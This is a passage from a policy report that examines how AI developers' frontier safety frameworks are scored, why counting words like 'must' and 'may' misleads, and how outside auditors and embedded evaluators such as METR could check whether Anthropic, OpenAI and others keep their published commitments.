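Meta listed the catastrophic outcomes it wanted to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud, and scored 75% for describing what risk it would tolerate. DeepMind referred to "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it and scored 10%. Meta also made more explicit commitments on modeling risks and on monitoring models after release. DeepMind relied more on phrases like "may be updated if deemed necessary", where the previous version of its document used "will".

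Meta's lead over DeepMind is too small to mean much. DeepMind was seven points ahead of Meta on treating risks and six behind on analyzing them. Because the four groups count equally, DeepMind would have come out ahead with about four more points in any one of them, and a more generous reading of a few sentences might have provided those. The comparison suggests that a company's wording can change its rank, whatever its engineers do.

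Scorers can also give a company too much credit for its wording. Naver earned 90% for how often it tests its models because it specified a test every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold. But the quarterly test was only a goal. The scorers seem to have given more weight to a precise number than to a firm promise.

The researchers acknowledged limits in their study. Because they scored only documents, a company with good practices would score badly if its framework was sparse, and a company could score well while breaking its promises. They noted, for example, that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card after committing to share its test results. They also checked whether a framework contained a process, not whether the process was good, so a company could score well for setting a danger threshold that was far too high. They accepted that reasonable people might disagree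 about whether a passage "partially" or "moderately" addressed a criterion.

Half of the table is also out of date, because Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI have since replaced the versions that SaferAI scored.

### Why counting modal verbs misleads

Counting the words "must", "will" and "may" takes less work than reading 12 frameworks against 65 criteria, but it can miss important commitments. The section on safety mitigations in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses "may" three times and never uses "must", "will", "shall" or "should", so someone counting words would conclude that OpenAI had promised nothing there. But the section also says that a model above the acceptable level of risk "is not deployed unless" OpenAI reduces the risk enough, which is one of the most important rules in the document.

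The three uses of "may" have two meanings. In two of them, OpenAI gives permission for a model with acceptable risk to continue in development or go into use. The third expresses a possibility, as OpenAI mentions conditions under which its reasoning "may no longer hold".

Rules about grammar can cause similar mistakes. Under Zhu's codebook, a coder includes a sentence only if its grammatical subject is the developer or someone with a named role there. Taken literally, this rule would exclude "the model is not deployed unless", whose subject is the model. A coder should include any claim about what the developer or its systems do, whatever its grammatical subject.

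A commitment with a firm verb can also depend on a condition that may never be met. According to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Meta clearly committed in 2025 to stop developing a model if its safeguards failed, but only when the model "would uniquely enable execution of a threat scenario". If a competitor's model could already enable the same harm, Meta's would not uniquely enable it, and the commitment would not apply.

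Zhu considered but rejected comparing versions by verb strength alone. Most of the material changes in the study affected something other than verb strength, such as a commitment's scope, who had to act, or what followed from a test result.

A change in the number of modal verbs may not reflect a change in a company's commitments. *The Deontic Gap* (Hart, Allred and colleagues, 2026) compared human writing with text from AI models and found that the models used "should", "have to" and "had to" less often than people did. They used more formal words, such as "must" and "cannot", at least as often as people did. The study covered stories, essays, answers to questions and advice, not corporate policies. If the pattern also holds for policies, a developer that began drafting its framework with AI might use "should" less often without changing its commitments.

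### What software can do

Software trained to find duties in legal texts has outperformed word lists. In *Agent-Specific Deontic Modality Detection in Legal Language*, Sancheti, Garimella and colleagues (2022) built the LEXDEMOD dataset from 7,092 sentences in 23 lease contracts. Annotators marked what each sentence meant for a particular party, since "Tenant shall pay the rent" gives the tenant a duty and the landlord a right. Where three annotators labeled the same sentences, their agreement (alpha) averaged 0.65.

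The dataset gives further evidence against counting modal verbs. "Shall" made up 44.6% of the expressions annotators marked, but it could signal a duty, a right, or the absence of a duty or right. About a fifth of the marked expressions, such as "agrees" and "is responsible for", contained no modal verb.

The researchers compared language models they had trained on the leases with a rule-based program that searched for listed expressions and used grammar to link them to a party. They scored both with F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines precision (the share of a program's labels that are right) with recall (the share of the true labels that it finds).

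| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | 80 | 47 | 49 |
| Best language model | 77 | 79 | 78 |
| Same model, not told which party to consider | 58 | 60 | 58 |

The rule-based program's findings were usually right, but it missed more than half of what was there. The language model did much better on leases, but its F1 fell from 78 to 48 on employment contracts. Sancheti and colleagues raised that to 65 by replacing the names of the parties during training, so that the model could not rely on words like "tenant". A safety framework differs from a lease even more than an employment contract does.

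LEXDEMOD's categories would also need changing, because they cover duties, rights, permissions and prohibitions but not aims or capability language. The researchers used only sentences that name a party, so they would have left out a rule such as "No model leaves without review".

Other software can pick out the parts of an obligation. Sleimi, Sannier and colleagues (2020), in *An Automated Framework for the Extraction of Semantic Legal Metadata from Legal Texts*, wrote rules for finding elements such as actors, conditions and exceptions in the laws of Luxembourg. On traffic law, which they had studied when writing the rules, precision was 97.2% and recall was 94.9%. On five other areas of law, recall was 92.4% but precision fell to 82.4%. These results are impressive, but the approach may work less well on safety frameworks, because the people who write them follow conventions much less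 consistently than people who draft laws.

Classifiers also exist for detecting vague wording in privacy policies and for judging how specific the commitments in companies' climate reports are. In the PromiseEval research competition, teams build systems that find promises in corporate reports and assess the evidence for them. These texts are probably closer to safety frameworks than leases or traffic laws are, because in them companies describe their own conduct to the public. But the researchers did not design these systems for AI safety documents, and good results on emissions targets would not show that the systems could recognize a hollow promise about red-teaming.

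Zhu is the only researcher described here who used software on AI safety frameworks. Zhu gave Claude models a written codebook and asked them to classify how 710 commitments had changed. Two other Claude models then coded a sample of 50. Their agreement with Zhu's final codes, measured by alpha, was 0.92 on whether a developer had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed a commitment. It was only about 0.6, below Krippendorff's limit, on whether the developer's own account had clearly identified the change.

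Agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement between people who work independently. All of Zhu's model coders came from one company, Anthropic, so they may make the same mistakes, and all followed rules that Zhu had written. They also judged Anthropic's own policies, although the results were not flattering to the company. Park and colleagues found that GPT-4o labeled almost every "must" or "should" as a duty, which is another reason for care, though GPT-4o is now an old model. A sensible compromise would be to have a model propose a code for every claim, have two people code a few hundred claims without seeing its answers, and report how well all three agree.

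### Writing to please the scorer

Companies can learn from any published scoring method how to raise their scores. SaferAI suggested specific improvements for every developer on every criterion, which are useful both to companies that want to improve and to those that only want to look better. The researchers warned that public assessments could encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputations.

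The easiest way to make a weak commitment sound strong is to put a firm verb such as "will" before an act that requires almost nothing. "We will consider pausing" sounds firmer than "we may pause", but the company could comply by briefly thinking about a pause. Under Zhu's ladder, a company could also move an aim to the top rung by rewriting "we aim to test" as "we test", though the new sentence might be untrue.

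A company could also raise the share of obligations in its framework by adding trivial promises that make nobody safer. If 40 of a framework's 100 claims are obligations and the company adds 50 promises such as to put a date on every page, 90 of the 150 claims are now obligations, and the share has risen from 40% to 60%.

Researchers can make gaming the scores less rewarding by scoring all ten parts of an obligation, so that "we will consider" gets little credit for its verb. They can also report separate scores for the few clauses that matter most, such as those on halting development or withholding a model, because padding elsewhere in the document doesn't affect those scores. Keeping some criteria secret would also help, but it would make the scores harder for outsiders to check.

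A developer that adds firm promises just to impress scorers also takes a risk, because the Attorney General can penalize it for breaking promises in the framework it publishes under California's law. Companies will therefore be most tempted to add promises that are very easy to keep, and scorers should be most suspicious of those.

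## Checking whether developers keep their commitments

To find out whether a company keeps its promises, someone has to compare each one with what the company did, because a well-worded framework doesn't show that the company follows it.

### Two promises put to the test

An auditor first restates the promise as a criterion that a stranger could apply, then lists every occasion on which the promise applied. The auditor checks all of them, or a random sample if there are too many, against evidence chosen in advance, and records every exception, including harmless ones. The table applies these steps to two sentences in Anthropic's policy.

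| Step | "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months" | "We will aim to minimize redactions" |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | No more than six months between reports | None that says how few redactions are few enough |
| Occasions | One interval so far | Every redaction in every public report |
| Sample | Unnecessary | All of them, or a random selection |
| Evidence | Publication dates | Both versions of the report, the reasons for each cut, drafts and messages |
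| Exceptions | None | The auditor can list doubtful cuts but can't say how many would break the promise |

The risk-report rule took effect on 24 February 2026, and the first report is dated that month. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) covered the second report on 14 August, ten days before the rule had been in effect for six months. Under a stricter count from the first report's publication, the second would be late only if the first had appeared before 14 February, when the rule did not yet exist. Anthropic therefore met the deadline, and its next report is due by mid-February 2027.

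The auditor has to interpret the range in "every 3-6 months". A report published two months after the last one would fall outside it, but hardly anyone would complain, so the sensible test is whether each report appears within six months of the last.

The same dates show that Anthropic also kept its promise to publish reports that are no more than 30 days out of date. According to Mowshowitz, the August report describes the company's models as of 15 July, exactly 30 days before 14 August.

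Neither result measures the quality of the reports. In the February report's section on automated research, Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low. METR wrote in its original review of that section, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion". Anthropic had still kept its promise to publish a report.

The first steps in checking redactions are straightforward. Anthropic must now disclose the existence of each redaction, so even an outsider can count them. An auditor with more access could read the missing text. METR did this for an earlier report, when Anthropic gave it a version with five passages that the public version lacked. The auditor could then ask why Anthropic cut each passage and whether anyone had suggested cutting less.

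The number of redactions alone doesn't show whether Anthropic kept its promise. The policy sets no maximum, and people who worry a lot about competitors might sincerely think that fifty was the minimum. Anthropic also promised only to aim for the minimum, so an unnecessary redaction would not be a breach if staff had tried to avoid it. An auditor who found a message telling staff to redact whatever they liked could report a breach. Without such evidence, the auditor should report the number of redactions and say that the promise can't be tested.

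Anthropic could make its statement about redactions testable by writing, "We will redact a passage only for one of the four reasons below, and we will state which." An auditor could check every redaction against that sentence, although people might still disagree about whether a reason applied.

### Samples and incomplete lists

Some promises apply too often for anyone to check every occasion. If an auditor checks 60 random occasions and finds no failures, the true failure rate is probably below 5%, because at a rate of 5% or more, a sample of that size would contain no failures less than 5% of the time (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). But if the true rate were 1%, the sample would contain no failures about 55% of the time (0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.55). A sample of 60 may therefore be large enough to check a rule about paperwork, but it is too small to check a safeguard against biological weapons.

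An incomplete list of products can weaken an audit more than a small sample does. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons missed contractors' platforms, which were also missing from the company's February risk report. An auditor who sampled only the products described in that report could have checked any number of exchanges without finding the gap. Auditors should therefore build their own list from an independent source, such as billing records or network logs, and compare it with the company's.

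### What companies did after promising the White House

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues checked whether 16 companies had kept their promises. Fifteen of the companies signed in 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using wording from the commitments, and looked for evidence the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator, and the whole team then settled the disagreements.

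OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. The average was 53%, and Apple scored lowest at 13%. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while those that signed that September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so the researchers suspected that the commitments fit the earlier signatories' business better.

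These figures measure how much companies disclosed as well as what they did. A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. This limitation matters most for the protection of model weights, where 11 companies scored zero. Some of them may have had good security and preferred not to describe it. Wang and colleagues give the average for this commitment as both 17% and 22.9%, but only 17% fits their other results, because five companies scored above zero and none met more than two of the three indicators, so the average can't have exceeded 21%.

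High scores can also be misleading. The commitment on marking AI-generated audio and images had the highest average, 92%, partly because half of the companies received points despite making no models that produce either. An auditor would have recorded "no occasions" for these companies instead of a pass. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84%.

The two scorers initially agreed on 75.6% of the combinations, which the researchers called substantial. But if each scorer gave about as many points as the final tally did, they would have agreed on half the combinations by chance. Kappa would then be about 0.51, well below Krippendorff's limit. The researchers said the ambiguous wording of the commitments was a core source of disagreement. For example, companies promised to work on "advancing privacy", and almost any company can point to something it has done for privacy.

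The study also can't show whether the promises changed what the companies did. Every company reported what its models could do, but companies have commercial reasons to advertise that anyway. Wang and colleagues suggested that signatories publish a report six months after making a promise, explaining what they had done and whether they would have done it without the promise.

### The Seoul deadline and Grok 4

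The promise at Seoul to publish a safety framework is much easier to check, because outsiders can see whether a company published one by the deadline. Of the sixteen original signatories, ten had published a framework for severe risks by the end of February 2025, if xAI's draft counts. Four of the other six, including Mistral AI, still had nothing comparable that December, ten months after the deadline, in plain breach of their voluntary promise.

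xAI's release of Grok 4 without a model card in July 2025 is harder to judge. The company had committed to sharing its test results, but the Seoul text doesn't say when a company must do so. xAI could have answered, as Google did about Gemini 2.5 Pro, that the information would come later. An auditor would have to report that xAI had not yet done what it promised and that the promise had no due date. People who used Grok 4 on its first day had no card to read either way.

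Wang and colleagues' evidence ends in December 2024, before most frameworks existed. Many promises in those frameworks concern internal steps that leave no public trace, so checking them requires access to the company.

### Checks that companies run or commission

Employees have the best access but the least independence. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy in 2024, it reported four shortfalls. Two were the late evaluations and the missing safety buffer. Anthropic had also replaced the test tasks named in its policy without updating the policy, and some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, such as letting it reason step by step. A company that wanted only to look good would probably not have volunteered these shortfalls. But Anthropic itself judged that all four posed minimal risk, and no outsider checked that judgment.

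In March 2026, Anthropic published a new version of its internal policy on reporting noncompliance, which lets employees ask informally about a possible violation, so someone who is unsure what a clause means can check before making an accusation.

Anthropic's roughly annual third-party review adds some independence, but it covers only whether the company followed its procedures. A reviewer could confirm that the board received a risk report without assessing the report's quality. "Roughly annual" also makes it unclear how late a review must be before the company has broken its commitment. A company that commissions a review also chooses the reviewer, and commissioning the review doesn't commit the company to publishing the result.

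Homewood and colleagues (2025) examined a broader version of this idea in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*. They argued that such reviews could improve compliance and reassure people inside and outside a company, but could also cost money, create security risks and damage the company's reputation. The paper offers minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive options for practical questions such as who should do the review, what they should see and how much they should disclose. A company could therefore start small, which makes it harder to argue that reviews are impractical.

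### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Part of their job would be "to verify adherence to safety practices and commitments". On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun receiving this access. Anthropic wants evaluators who hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially.

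METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed it. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes a later assessment for which METR had much deeper access.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give some of the terms.

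| Evaluator | Access | Independence | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, on misalignment in Anthropic's August report | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Outside nonprofit | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but did neither |
| METR, inside Anthropic | Six staff with company equipment and internal tools; about 15 interviews for the first assessment | No payment, but free use of Anthropic's models for the work | No veto; Anthropic can redact, and METR can disclose that it did |
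| Apollo Research, inside OpenAI | Six staff for four months, within an agreed scope | OpenAI's protocols cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods | Can publish and explain the limits on its work; OpenAI can redact and ask for delays |
| Transluce, inside OpenAI | Staff on site for six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests | The same protocols | Can publish; OpenAI can redact and ask for delays |

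Over the eleven weeks to 29 October, the six people from METR together put in the hours of about two and a half full-time staff.

Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small for the job and too close to Anthropic. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. The rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify many of these staff. Gyges also objected that Anthropic can take back any authority it gives METR, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisors.

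The last objection is the hardest to answer, because an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism, and readers can't tell how often it does. METR has shown some independence by criticizing Anthropic's February report and by telling readers how much of its own evidence Anthropic removed.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. When a committee of the British Parliament asked about the redactions, Anthropic refused to provide the missing material. White's letter to the committee's chair, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), explained that the material was commercially sensitive and could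 speed up other developers. "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," she wrote. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR, though the table at least shows them where they are doing so.

### Altman's promise of access

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, vowed that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Outsiders can test that promise against the terms of the new program. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive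 conversation.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to talk to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. One of its managers said the assessors had "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models".

That may be true, but few employees work under such restrictions, so the program does not yet meet Altman's description. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reached the same conclusion while welcoming the voluntary program. Mowshowitz thought the program might satisfy a separate pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies agreed to work with independent auditors or evaluators. OpenAI can also point out that it called this a "first phase". An auditor would need a deadline for the access before calling the shortfall a breach.

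### What evaluators can verify

Access is of limited use if the company has said nothing definite enough to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worried that talk of verifying and auditing was "putting the cart before the horse", because companies do not make structured claims about risk that an evaluator could cleanly confirm or refute. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a partial remedy, which is to build each assessment around specific safety claims by the developer that evaluators would try to verify or falsify.

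Cotra's objection is strong for claims about how dangerous a model is. It is weaker for procedural promises, since an evaluator doesn't need a mature science of risk to find out whether a committee saw a document. But many of the most important promises depend on a judgment about danger or capability.

METR's assessment shows the difficulty. One way for an Anthropic model to count as "highly capable" is for AI progress to reach double its normal pace, plausibly because of automated research. Bot Mutiny reported METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's own index of capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. When METR included other developers' models, its estimate of the speedup fell to 1.4.

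The threshold of 2 falls within METR's interval, so even evaluators with unusual access could not determine whether Anthropic had reached it. METR also used March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline, while Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest extended progress without significant help from AI. Anthropic said it broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, but it still decides for itself whether it has crossed the threshold.

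METR's published assessments from this autumn cover the level of risk and the speed of research. They do not go through Anthropic's policy clause by clause, although Amodei's original description of the job included checking whether Anthropic kept its commitments. An evaluator already inside the company could do a clause-by-clause check with little extra work, particularly if Anthropic first listed its commitments.

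### A register of commitments

Outsiders could ask developers to publish such a list, with a number for every commitment. An entry for the risk-report duty might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number | 14 |
| Commitment | Publish a risk report every three to six months |
| In force since | 24 February 2026 |
| Criterion | No more than six months between publication dates |
| Person responsible | Responsible Scaling Officer |
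| Evidence | Publication dates |
| Last result | Passed, August 2026 |
| Next due | 14 February 2027 at the latest |

The number and the person responsible are invented. Zhu traced at most 73 commitments in any one framework. If staff spent an hour per quarter on each, the register would take 292 hours a year, or just over seven weeks of one person's time, which is a trivial expense for a company that trains frontier models.

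Developers would more likely object that a register encourages staff to treat commitments as a checklist and gives lawyers a list of targets. The first objection has some merit, because a company could pass 70 easy tests and fail the three that matter. Developers could reduce the problem by marking the commitments most directly related to catastrophic risk and reporting on those first.

### Definitions and an interpreter

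A developer could define "will", "should" and "may" in half a page and copy most of it from Bradner. The hard part would come afterward, when lawyers went through the framework and changed every "will" that the company did not mean as a promise. Critics would see fewer apparent commitments and might accuse the company of retreating. Readers would still be better off, because they would no longer be relying on promises the company never intended to make.

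Outsiders could also ask for a named interpreter from outside the company, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has. The interpreter would need payment, secure access and enough technical knowledge to understand the question. Developers would worry about leaks and release delays while the interpreter decided.

A less demanding option is to keep the internal interpreter but require the company to publish each ruling before relying on it. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to publish its reading of the safeguards clause before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, rather than on the same day.

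### Change logs and notice

Dated change logs are the easiest thing to request, because some developers already keep them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, its archive of past goals, is a good model, and doing the same for every commitment would take little work. Developers may dislike this because journalists could report any change labeled "weakened," but people can already compare the old and new texts, and an unexplained change may look worse.

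Requiring developers to give notice before ending a commitment would burden them the most. If Anthropic had owed 60 days' notice before dropping its promise to pause, it would have had to announce the change by 26 December 2025 to end the promise on 24 February 2026. The promise would have stayed in force until then, so if a new model had met the conditions for a pause in January, Anthropic would have had to pause or openly break its promise.

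Developers would object that they sometimes need to change a rule quickly, for instance when it requires them to describe a safeguard that attackers have learned to exploit. An exception for urgent security changes would solve this, provided the company had to publish its reasons soon afterward. Developers would also say that a competitor could take advantage of the delay. This is a fair objection to a long notice period before changing a promise to stop work, but not to notice before a company stops publishing reports or using outside reviewers. Even for the promise to pause, 30 days' notice would have warned someone deciding in early February whether to take a job at Anthropic.
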